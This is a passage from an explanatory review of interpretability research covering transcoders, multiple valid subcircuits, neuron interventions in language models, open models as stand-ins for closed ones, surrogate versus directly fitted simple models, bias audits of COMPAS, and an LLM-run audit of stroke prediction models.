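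Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary model, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model whose units are known. They trained it on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Its neurons are fairly easy to interpret. For one prompt about a hungry boy, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat", and reversing a neuron that responds to hunger sharply lowered that probability.

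Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder on one layer, giving it the correct number of features and the correct limit on how many could be active. It reproduced the layer's output with only 1% error but recovered the individual neurons rather poorly. When they paired each neuron's true output vector with the closest one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709 (an angle of about 45 degrees), where 1 would be perfect. A sparse autoencoder, an older method that models a layer's output without using its input, did much worse, at 0.465, so modelling the computation does help.

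Besides making these comparisons, researchers can test a feature in the original model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes the procedure. Researchers change the feature's value from $z$ to $z'$, add the difference this would make, $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, to the output of the real MLP layer, and let the rest of the original model run.

Some transcoder explanations have passed this kind of test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a well-known case in which a replacement model seemed to show that a language model reached its answer through an intermediate step representing Texas. When researchers altered that step, the original model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The paper argues that this check is partly independent of the replacement model, because a misleading replacement model would tend to predict effects that never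 appear in the original. The changed answer is good evidence that the later layers treat those activations as information about a state.

It is weaker evidence about how the earlier layer produced them. In the simplified example above, switching off the memorised feature on the input (1, 1, 1) changes the transcoder's output from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0). Adding the same change to the original layer's output also gives (0, 0, 0). The memorised feature passes the test even though nothing in the original layer corresponds to it, because the test changes the layer's output after the layer has computed it. Changing the layer's input, as in the last two rows of the table, would expose the mismatch between the transcoder and the layer.

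### Many subcircuits for one network

Every part of a subcircuit is a part of the network, so subcircuits seem to avoid this problem, but one network can contain many that work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to try every possible subcircuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed.

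Each of those subcircuits could also be interpreted in many ways. The network's task can be broken into simpler steps in more than one way. One method is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, and another is to check whether only the first is on or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues looked for every consistent way to assign such logical steps to the neurons and found an average of about 536 per subcircuit.

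They also worked in the other direction, from a proposed algorithm to neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each match by intervening on both the algorithm and the network, replacing an intermediate result with its value from another input and checking whether the two outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements of neurons, so even a perfect score on this test didn't identify one algorithm.

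The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network, and fell when one network had to learn several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. This gives some hope for large models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but nobody can enumerate their possible explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subcircuits.

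The network still performs one calculation, which uses all its neurons. The experiment leaves open which part of that calculation should count as the explanation. A subcircuit that gives the right answers on its own may contribute little when the whole network is running.

Two online essays used a similar toy network to see which tests could narrow the choice of subcircuit. The two best subcircuits behaved equally well on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, so input-output tests couldn't separate them. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* then altered a neuron shared by the subcircuit and the full network, and compared how their outputs changed. With realistic values, one of the two candidates followed the full network slightly better. Using extreme values inside the subcircuits was uninformative, probably because they pushed the neurons to their limits. Using extreme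 values in the neurons outside a subcircuit changed the full network's behaviour for every candidate, so none of the excluded neurons could safely be treated as irrelevant.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* adds four tests that transplant activations between runs on two different inputs:

| Test | What the experimenter transplants | A good subcircuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The subcircuit's activations from the first run into the second | The first answer returns |
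| Necessity | The subcircuit's activations from the second run into the first | The first answer disappears |
| Completeness | Everything else from the first run into the second | The first answer does not return |
| Independence | Everything else from the second run into the first | The first answer remains |

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. The same candidate as before scored best on the other two measures, which test the neurons that an explanation leaves out. But different sets of connections among its neurons all got the same scores. In this example, interventions distinguished between sets of neurons that input-output tests could not, but they didn't determine how the neurons were connected.

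### Interventions in larger models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive testing to real language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time, which have only 4,096 subsets. The first experiment used two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also had a similar effect on new questions.

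When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The model needs those neurons to be on, so the effect of removing them looks like strong evidence that they help it recall capitals, but it reveals little about where the answer comes from.

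A second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Yavuz recorded the neurons' values while the model answered only the first step, "France", and inserted them while it answered the full question. In 26 of 32 cases across three models, the model then began its answer with the intermediate step instead of the correct final answer. Random neurons never had this effect. This group did pass a demanding causal test, but part of the effect was disruption, because values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer.

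Inserting all 12 values reversed the model's preference in 28 cases, but the whole group was rarely necessary. In some cases one neuron was enough, and in 17 either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. An engineer who finds one of these subsets has found a cause of the model's answer, but can't assume it is the only one.

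Having several subcircuits may be less of a problem than it seems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 subcircuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier. They varied only how common the words (strictly, tokens) were. The subcircuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the subcircuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Activations from rare and common words were also interchangeable.

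A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models that used separate components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the search algorithm gave different results even when they repeated it on the same kind of words, so it was probably choosing arbitrarily among redundant routes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which the subcircuits found by searches changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

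The copying result doesn't contradict Méloux and colleagues, whose interpretations did involve different algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as single components, so they could not have seen different algorithms inside them. Their advice to repeat the search and keep the connections that most runs select is sensible in both cases. They also recommend testing exactly those connections. The common shortcut of keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components raised the apparent accuracy of some subcircuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

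### One language model as a stand-in for another

Outsiders cannot use any of these methods when a company keeps its model's internals secret. Researchers often study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta tested whether findings carry over this way. They call the open model a surrogate, but nobody had trained it to imitate the closed one. Whatever the two models have in common comes from similar designs, data and training.

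They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on several tests. The main one was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question, they measured how strongly a model preferred "true" to "false", using the log odds $\ell$. They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change:

$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{full prompt}) - \ell(\text{prompt without the sentence})$$

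This change is the sentence's attribution. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions. Both run from 0 to 1. Unlike the $R^2$ used for surrogates, a squared correlation ignores differences of scale, so a model whose log odds are always twice another's can still score 1.

Median prediction fidelity was 0.718, and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences mattered to it. Repeated measurements of the same attributions agreed at 0.913 or better, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. Attribution fidelity fell to 0.168 when single words were removed instead of sentences.

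But part of the gap comes from pooling the questions. Two competent models will both lean towards "true" when that is the correct answer and towards "false" when it isn't. This alone produces a high correlation, even if their confidence on individual questions is otherwise unrelated. It doesn't raise the correlation between attributions in the same way, because subtracting one log odds from another cancels the general lean. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also split the questions by correct answer.

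| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within each answer the gap nearly disappears, and where both models are right it reverses. The last two rows need some caution too, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log odds, which tends to lower the correlation. But the table is inconsistent with any simple rule that models agree more about answers than about reasons. The pooled figure does show that high prediction fidelity can come mostly from both models answering correctly.

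For the open models, Chlenski and colleagues could also measure agreement on internal signals, which they call mechanistic fidelity. Attention patterns agreed closely, with a median of 0.904, but one model's attention hardly predicted another's attributions, with a median of 0.002. Two models can therefore attend to the same parts of a prompt to a similar degree and still respond differently when those parts are removed. Removing a sentence also shifted the models' final activations by similar amounts (0.843), but agreement was much lower on how far the shift pointed towards "true" or "false" (0.201). Judged by attention patterns alone, the models would have seemed nearly interchangeable.

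Even high attribution fidelity would not establish a shared mechanism, but it could be enough for someone who only wants to know which evidence a closed model relied on. The best open stand-in for GPT-4o was Qwen 2.5-14B, though its usefulness varied a lot between questions. On the third of questions where a single sentence gave Qwen's answer the most support, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for counting shared words. On the remaining questions, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's overall confidence in its answer did not indicate which group a question belonged to.

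These results cover multiple-choice tasks and models from 2025 or earlier. Measuring either kind of fidelity also requires the closed model's probabilities for its possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Anthropic's Claude models don't provide them, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave both families out.

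## Fitting the simple model to the black box or to the raw data

An analyst who has recorded outcomes can get a readable model without a black box, by fitting a direct model to those outcomes. In a 2021 survey of about 70 papers on interpretability, Hase and Shen complain that researchers working on feature importance rarely say which of three things they are describing: one trained model, the models that a training procedure tends to produce, or the task itself. A surrogate describes one trained model, while a direct model describes the task.

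One experiment they summarise shows how the answers can differ. Researchers greyed out a random 90% of the pixels in every photograph and trained a new image classifier on the rest. Its accuracy was 63%, compared with 77% for the original. A classifier can therefore do much of the task without most of the pixels, but the original may still have used them.

The choice between a surrogate and a direct model may nevertheless make little difference. A good black box predicts roughly what happens on average, so a simple model fitted to its predictions should resemble one fitted to the outcomes. Some algebra makes this argument precise and shows when it fails.

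### How far apart the two models can be

Let $Y$ be an applicant's outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and let $m(x)$ be the true average outcome, meaning the share of all applicants with features $x$ who default. Nobody observes $m$ directly. For any model $g$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-g(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-m(X))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(m(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]$$

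The first part on the right is the same for every $g$, because it comes from the unpredictability of individual applicants. With unlimited data, the direct model $g_D$ is therefore the member of the simple class closest to $m$. The surrogate $g_S$ is the member closest to the black box $f$. Closeness here means the root-mean-square difference over the evaluation distribution:

$$\lVert a-b \rVert = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(X)-b(X))^2\bigr]}$$

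For linear models on a fixed list of features, finding the closest member is like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a flat surface. Two points can't land further apart on the surface than they were to begin with, so

$$\lVert g_S-g_D \rVert \le \lVert f-m \rVert$$

The same holds for any class of simple models that is closed and convex. A class is convex if any weighted average of two of its models is also in the class, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its models.

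Suppose the black box has an error of 0.05, meaning its probabilities are typically about five percentage points from the true rates. The linear surrogate and the linear direct model then differ by at most 0.05 on the same measure. Their predictions can differ by 25 percentage points or more for at most 4% of applicants.

The models are often closer than that. With $P$ for the operation of finding the closest linear model,

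$$g_S-g_D = P(f-m)$$

A linear model fitted to the black box differs from one fitted to the raw data by the part of the black box's error that a linear model can express. If the error is unrelated to any of the listed features and averages zero, the two models are identical, however large the error is.

### Similar accuracy from different trees

Small trees don't form a convex class. The average of a tree that tests debt and a tree that tests late payments needs both tests, so it may exceed the size limit. A small error in the black box can therefore produce a very different tree. There is still a limit on how much accuracy the surrogate loses:

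$$\lVert g_S-m \rVert \le \lVert g_S-f \rVert + \lVert f-m \rVert \le \lVert g_D-f \rVert + \lVert f-m \rVert \le \lVert g_D-m \rVert + 2\lVert f-m \rVert$$

The middle step holds because the surrogate is the closest tree to the black box, so the direct tree can't be closer. If the black box's error is 0.05, the surrogate's distance from the true rates exceeds the direct tree's by at most 0.10. (Ordinary algorithms don't always find the closest tree, so real trees can exceed this limit.)

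In an invented example, 10% of applicants default if they have neither late payments nor high debt. Late payments add 36 percentage points to the risk and high debt adds 43, but the black box swaps these two numbers. The four groups (neither, late payments only, high debt only, both) are the same size, so the black box's error is almost exactly 0.05. Each tree may use only one test.

| Applicant has | True default rate | Black box | Direct tree, tests debt | Surrogate tree, tests late payments |
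|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Late payments only | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| High debt only | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The two trees' predictions differ by 43 points for half the applicants. Yet the direct tree's distance from the true rates is 0.18 and the surrogate's is 0.22, so a lender who only wanted reasonable predictions overall would lose little by using the surrogate. But using it to judge which feature matters more would lead to the wrong conclusion.

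So even with an accurate black box and unlimited data, the view holds only in part. Fitting the simple model to the black box instead of the raw data makes little difference to overall accuracy or to a linear model's predictions, but it can completely change which features a small tree uses.

### When outcomes are scarce

Real analysts may have only a few hundred recorded outcomes. If a leaf of a direct tree holds 25 past cases with a true risk of 30%, the standard error of its estimate is

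$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{25}} \approx 0.09$$

The leaf could easily show a risk of 20% or 40%. Reducing its standard error to 0.05 would take 84 cases. With a surrogate, the analyst can fill the same leaf with thousands of queries and average the black box's scores. This removes nearly all the sampling noise but leaves the black box's own error, which may well be smaller than 0.09.

Fitting the tree to the black box can help even though the black box usually learned from the same few hundred outcomes. The data-processing inequality implies that the black box's predictions can't contain more information about borrowers than those outcomes and its learning algorithm's assumptions together provide. But an ordinary tree fitted to the outcomes uses them inefficiently, because it estimates the risk in each leaf from only that leaf's 25 cases and ignores very similar applicants just across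 the boundary. Many black boxes pool information from such neighbours.

Pooling cases can help a great deal, but a black box that does so helps only if its assumptions suit the data. Suppose there are 500 cases in 20 age bands of 25 people each, with risks not far from 30%. Twenty separate averages have a typical error of 0.09. If risk changes steadily with age, a straight line fitted to all 500 cases has a typical error of about 0.03, because it requires estimating two numbers instead of 20. A tree fitted to the line's predictions benefits from the smaller error. If risk jumps at a certain age, however, the line will be wrong on both sides of the jump, and the tree will have the same error.

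Queries also help with choosing a tree's deeper tests, which is what TREPAN uses them for.

### Trees from networks and trees from data

Craven compared TREPAN's trees with trees grown directly from the training data by two other methods. One was C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm. The other was ID2-of-3+, which is the fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of m-of-n tests as TREPAN. The table gives each method's accuracy on unseen cases.

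| Task | Examples | Neural network | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Stress in English words | 5,438 | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| DNA promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |

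TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of direct tree in five of the six tasks, and the advantage over both was statistically significant for protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults. For heart disease, the surrogate closed seven points of the 8.3-point accuracy gap between the better direct tree and the network. That was the smallest dataset, which fits the explanation that surrogates help when outcomes are scarce. But the surrogate also did better on protein-coding DNA, which had 20,000 examples, perhaps because a tree's deeper branches can contain few cases even in a large dataset.

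The exception was word stress, where ID2-of-3+ was significantly better. Craven attributes this to the size limit on TREPAN's trees, which had about 26 tests each, compared with 137 for ID2-of-3+. In general, TREPAN's accuracy didn't come from bigger trees. For protein-coding DNA, its trees had nine tests, compared with 153 for C4.5 and 63 for ID2-of-3+. But an m-of-n test can mention many features, and measured by the number of features mentioned, TREPAN's trees for promoters were 15 times as complex as C4.5's.

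Craven chose these six tasks because neural networks did better on them than ordinary trees. The results therefore show what a surrogate can gain when the black box is better, but not how often that happens. The telephone comparison was also uneven, because its black box combined 20 neural networks whose initial design came from the rules of an expert system, and the trees fitted directly to the data never received those rules. Some of the surrogate's advantage may have come from the expert knowledge in the rules.

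A further test, on the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, was uneven in a similar way because the neural network had learned from the size of price changes, while the direct trees learned only whether the rate rose or fell. On 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time, TREPAN's tree 60.6% and the best direct tree 59.3%. The difference between the two trees, about three days, is not statistically significant. However, TREPAN's tree was much easier to read, with five tests instead of 78.

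### Controlling for the size of the tree

A surrogate may look better than a direct model only because it is larger, or because nobody tuned the direct model properly. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, found that most earlier studies had not ruled out these explanations. They built a framework, PRELIM, to compare the methods on 30 datasets, with only 100 or 400 training cases at a time.

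PRELIM trains a black box, either a random forest or boosted trees, both of which combine many decision trees. It generates artificial cases, labels them with the black box's predictions, adds the real training cases with their real outcomes, and fits a simple model to the mixture. When the simple model was a decision tree, the mixture usually had 100,000 cases. Leaving out the real cases made almost no difference, so the results also apply to surrogates fitted only to the black box's predictions.

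When trees could grow freely, almost every way of generating cases produced a better tree than fitting one directly to the data. That changed when the researchers limited both trees to eight leaves, or tuned the size of the directly fitted tree and allowed the other tree no more leaves than that. Under these limits, with 400 training cases, six of the generators tended to produce a worse tree than the data alone did. One of the six sampled uniformly, and another varied each feature separately, much as TREPAN does.

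Four generators did help under these limits. All of them produce new cases close to real ones, which roughly preserves the relations between features. With one of these generators, the accuracy gap between the surrogate and the black box was 20% to 60% smaller than the direct tree's gap. For tuned trees, a random forest and 400 training cases, the surrogate was more accurate than the direct tree in 479 comparisons, less accurate in 207 and equally accurate in 64. Each dataset supplied 25 of these comparisons, so they are not independent. An analyst with a single dataset still faces a considerable risk that the surrogate will be less accurate than the direct tree.

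PRELIM is better evidence than Craven's experiments that surrogates can be more accurate when outcomes are scarce. It covers more datasets, and the researchers didn't select them for good black-box performance. But PRELIM also shows that even with unlimited queries, a small tree fitted to the wrong ones can be worse than one fitted to 400 real outcomes.

### Using the black box only to prepare the data

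Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019) tried a compromise in *SAFE ML*. Their method uses the black box to prepare the features but fits the final model to recorded outcomes. It measures how the black box's average prediction changes with each numerical feature, then splits the feature into intervals at the points where the average changes sharply. It also merges categories that get similar predictions. Finally, it trains a logistic regression or decision tree on the simplified features.

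In one artificial dataset, the outcome jumped where a numeric variable crossed −3 and 2.5. Logistic regression can't represent such jumps, and its accuracy was 73.6%. The black box, made of boosted trees, reached 96.0%, and logistic regression with the simplified features reached 97.6%. This final model could be more accurate than the black box because it had few parameters to estimate and was fitted to the real outcomes, so it didn't have to copy the black box's errors.

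The improvement of 24 points is partly due to the choice of baseline. An ordinary decision tree can find the steps without a black box, and it was right 92.8% of the time. The best refined models beat that tree by less than five points.

Across six datasets, two types of simple model and two measures of performance, the method improved on the plain model in 22 of 24 comparisons. This probably overstates the benefit, because Gosiewska and colleagues tried 25 settings for each black box and kept the one with the best result on the test data, an advantage the plain models didn't have. They also used only one split into training and test cases. The idea is still attractive because the black box's features, including any it gets wrong, are tested again on real outcomes.

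### A newer comparison and its hidden subtrees

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, explicitly use surrogates to interpret data. They reason that a black box that predicts better than simple models may have captured more of the data's structure, and recommend a surrogate only when the black box predicts better.

One simulation used a sample of 50 points from a complicated function of two variables, defined at 2,601 points. A direct tree was fitted to the sample, and a surrogate tree was fitted to the predictions of a random forest trained on the same sample. Both were compared with a tree fitted to all 2,601 points. Over 100 repetitions, the median squared error was 20.32 for the direct tree and 12.14 for the surrogate. The forest had no data beyond the 50 points, so the improvement must have come from how it used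 them.

Lu and Lee also predicted house prices in Boston from a standard dataset of 506 districts. The squared error was 24.9 for an ordinary tree, 10.9 for a random forest and 14.9 for a surrogate of the forest. The surrogate recovered about 70% of the forest's advantage over the ordinary tree, but most of the surrogate is unreadable. It has a few carefully chosen tests at the top and large subtrees underneath, which Lu and Lee don't expect anyone to interpret. The 14.9 is the error of the whole structure, so it doesn't show that a tree small enough to read would do as well. It might not, because Lu and Lee sample uniformly, which helped large trees in PRELIM but not small ones.

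To make the readable tests stable, Lu and Lee draw 100 sets of artificial cases for each test and keep the most common result. In the simulation, the same feature was chosen at least 97% of the time at every test. This shows that the surrogate is a stable description of one particular forest, but not that a forest trained on another 50 points would lead to the same tree.

Changing the type of black box did change the tree. For house prices, the three most important features in the forest's surrogate were the social status of the neighbourhood, the number of rooms and air pollution. The surrogate of a support vector machine, another kind of black box, had crime in place of air pollution, and two of its branches contained no real districts.

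Lu and Lee consider both interpretations valid and suggest that a property consultant could choose the one that suits the client's interests. That is poor advice if the client wants to know what affects house prices, because a client's interest in crime isn't evidence that crime matters more than pollution. The two trees describe two different models, so an analyst who wants to describe the housing data should check both against the recorded prices and be wary of any feature that is important in only one of them.

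### When the inputs change

The limit on the difference between a surrogate and a direct model holds only for the evaluation distribution. Suppose a black box is wrong by 0.4 about one kind of applicant, who makes up 1% of the total, and by 0.03 about everyone else. Its root-mean-square error is 0.05. If those applicants become a quarter of the total, the error rises to 0.20, and a surrogate may be far from the truth. A direct model fitted to the old records may do no better, because they contain so few of these applicants.

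The best small tree can also change even if the risks stay the same. In the example of debt and late payments, the direct tree tests debt because debt makes the larger difference and half the applicants have high debt. If only a tenth of next year's applicants have high debt, late payments become the best single test, although the true default rate in each of the four groups has not changed.

A surrogate can be updated sooner. The bank may have to wait years to find out which of the new applicants default, but it can query the black box about them immediately and fit a new tree. Arzamasov and colleagues tested something similar by giving PRELIM real cases without their outcomes and using the black box to label them. The resulting models tended to be more accurate than those fitted to even the best artificial cases, although there were usually fewer real cases. In that experiment, however,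 the new cases came from the same source as the old ones. If the applicants have really changed, the new tree still describes the black box's predictions well, but the bank needs new outcomes to check whether those predictions are right.

### Reading the difference as evidence of bias

The argument that the choice makes little difference assumes that the black box is nearly right, but an auditor wants to find out whether it is. Any difference between the surrogate and the direct model is useful to the auditor because it shows part of the black box's error.

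Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) made this into a method in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*. They take a dataset that contains both a risk score and the outcome the score was meant to predict. They fit one readable model to the score and another of the same type to the outcome, using the same people and features. They include features such as race even if the black box doesn't use them. If a feature contributes more to the score than to the outcome, they treat the excess as evidence of bias.

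Both models are additive, with the form

$$\beta_0 + \sum_j h_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each $h_j$ is a curve showing how the prediction changes with one feature, and each $h_{jk}$ shows how it changes with a pair of features. A reader can plot the curve for age from both models on the same axes. Tan and colleagues rejected decision trees because small changes in the data can produce a different tree, and that difference could look like bias.

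The two curves will never match exactly, so to tell real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues refit both models to many resampled versions of the data and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the curves. The calculation accounts for both models being fitted to data from the same people. If the interval excludes zero, they conclude that the score and the outcome really differ on that feature.

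They applied the method to ProPublica's data on COMPAS scores, with these results:

| Feature | Score model compared with outcome model |
|---|---|
| Age 18 or 19 | Lower risk |
| Age 20 to 70 | About the same |
| Race | Higher risk for black and Native American defendants, lower for white defendants |
| Prior offences | About the same |
| Sex | Higher risk for women, lower for men |

Tan and colleagues suspect that COMPAS distinguishes poorly between the sexes because most of the people in the data were men, and that this explains the result for sex. They were not looking for bias by sex or in favour of teenagers, and they see such discoveries as a major advantage of the method. These discoveries are useful, but when auditors examine many features, some intervals will exclude zero by chance, so an unexpected difference is best confirmed on new data.

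The surrogate for COMPAS matched its scores only roughly, with a typical error of about two points on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so the surrogate reproduced only about half of their variation. A random forest did no better, which suggests that important inputs were missing from the public data.

These curves therefore don't establish how COMPAS works. The curve for age shows unexpectedly low scores for 18- and 19-year-olds, but Rudin and colleagues found that age itself adds most to the score for the youngest defendants. The low scores may come from questionnaire answers that neither team had. Similarly, the result for race doesn't show that COMPAS uses race.

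Low fidelity is less of a problem for the comparison between the models. An auditor can ask whether people with the same recorded age, race, sex and criminal history get higher scores, on average, than their outcomes justify. That question has an answer even if half the variation in scores comes from unseen inputs. But the answer depends on converting 1-to-10 scores and yes-or-no outcomes to a common scale, and a poor conversion could create a difference where there is no bias. The outcomes may also be biased, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

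The result for race and an earlier finding from the same county can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Flores and colleagues found that, among people with low scores, police rearrested a somewhat larger share of black defendants than of white defendants, which taken alone suggests that the scores were slightly too low for black defendants. But Flores and colleagues compared people with the same score, while Tan and colleagues compared people with the same recorded features. Auditors who report "bias" should therefore say which people they compared.

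A risk model from the Chicago Police Department allowed a better test of whether the surrogate can identify the black box's inputs. The dataset had 16 variables, and the department had said that its model used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave their surrogate all 16, and it put almost no weight on the other eight. The model fitted to outcomes relied on most of those eight, so their low weight in the surrogate wasn't merely due to their being uninformative. The surrogate probably succeeded because the data included every variable the black box used, so no other variable had to serve as a proxy for a missing one.

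The comparison can also miss an error. When Tan and colleagues replaced the additive models with linear and logistic regression, each model had a single coefficient for age. The difference between those coefficients was not significant, and the discrepancy for the youngest defendants disappeared. The formula $P(f-m)$ predicts this for linear models, since the difference between the surrogate and the direct model contains only errors that the simple class can express. If the two models agree, the black box may be right, or its errors may be of a kind that neither can represent.

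## From a description of the model to facts about the world

Many people who fit a surrogate have no interest in the black box itself. A doctor studying a model of stroke deaths usually wants to learn about strokes, and hopes that the model has picked up something that doctors have missed. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The surrogate's predictions closely match the black box's.
2. The black box's predictions closely match what happens to patients.
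3. So the patterns in the surrogate are real patterns among patients.

The two premises imply that the surrogate predicts well, but not that every pattern in it is real. For instance, when a black box swapped the effects of debt and late payments, the surrogate tree still predicted reasonably well but tested the feature that mattered less.

Weak patterns are especially doubtful, because a model can be wrong about them with almost no loss of accuracy. Suppose every patient has a 20% risk of death, and a black box wrongly adds 0.15 to the log odds for a fifth of them, which raises their predicted risk to 22.5%. The mistake increases the average squared error from 0.16 to about 0.1601. No ordinary test of accuracy would detect it, and a surrogate with high fidelity would reproduce it. Yet any pattern that doctors have missed is likely to be weak, since they have usually noticed the strong ones.

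### Evidence that connects a model to its subject

A pattern can also be real in the records without meaning what it seems to mean. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its subject, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from the model, rather than its opacity.

A completely transparent model can have this problem. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up in segregated blocks. This showed that mild preferences could segregate a neighbourhood, but the model couldn't explain segregation in any real neighbourhood until researchers had evidence that people move for this reason. They found limited evidence of this only many years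 later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One detects skin cancer in photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles are dangerous.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its builders suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient has had the test is little help in predicting the disease. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which may be a sign of disease but don't cause it.

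The last network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of a gay person and five of a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its builders took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

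These examples show that even an accurate model needs outside evidence to support conclusions about its subject. They give weaker support to the claim that opacity does little harm, because someone had to discover that the last network used grooming before anyone could object. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, point out that Schelling's model had clearly labelled parts from the start. With a trained network, researchers can't look for evidence about its link to its subject until they know what the network's internal features represent. A surrogate can help by turning part of the network's behaviour into a claim specific enough to test, though only testing can show how often such claims are true.

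### An audit of 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026) studied this question in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later. Each model received 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Half of the models predicted death within six months, and half predicted death or dependency at six months.

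For each of the two outcomes, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each feature and a few pairs of features. They then made three copies of each of these eight models and planted a different flaw in each, giving 32 models, 24 of them flawed. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost part of their field of vision. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as drowsiness. The third had a sudden jump in predicted risk with no medical basis, such as an increase of 1.0 in the log odds of a bad outcome above age 69.

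The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could invent patients, query the model being audited about them and do calculations, but it couldn't see that model's internals or any real patient's outcome. It audited every model three times. For each audit, it had to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect. The prompt included a description of the three kinds of problem but no mention of planted flaws.

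GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were very faithful. On the later patients, they reproduced the models' log odds with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst had designed. But they had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang acknowledge that no clinician could take in one that long at a glance. A surrogate of that length is hardly interpretable, and the comparison doesn't show which kind would be more faithful at the same length.

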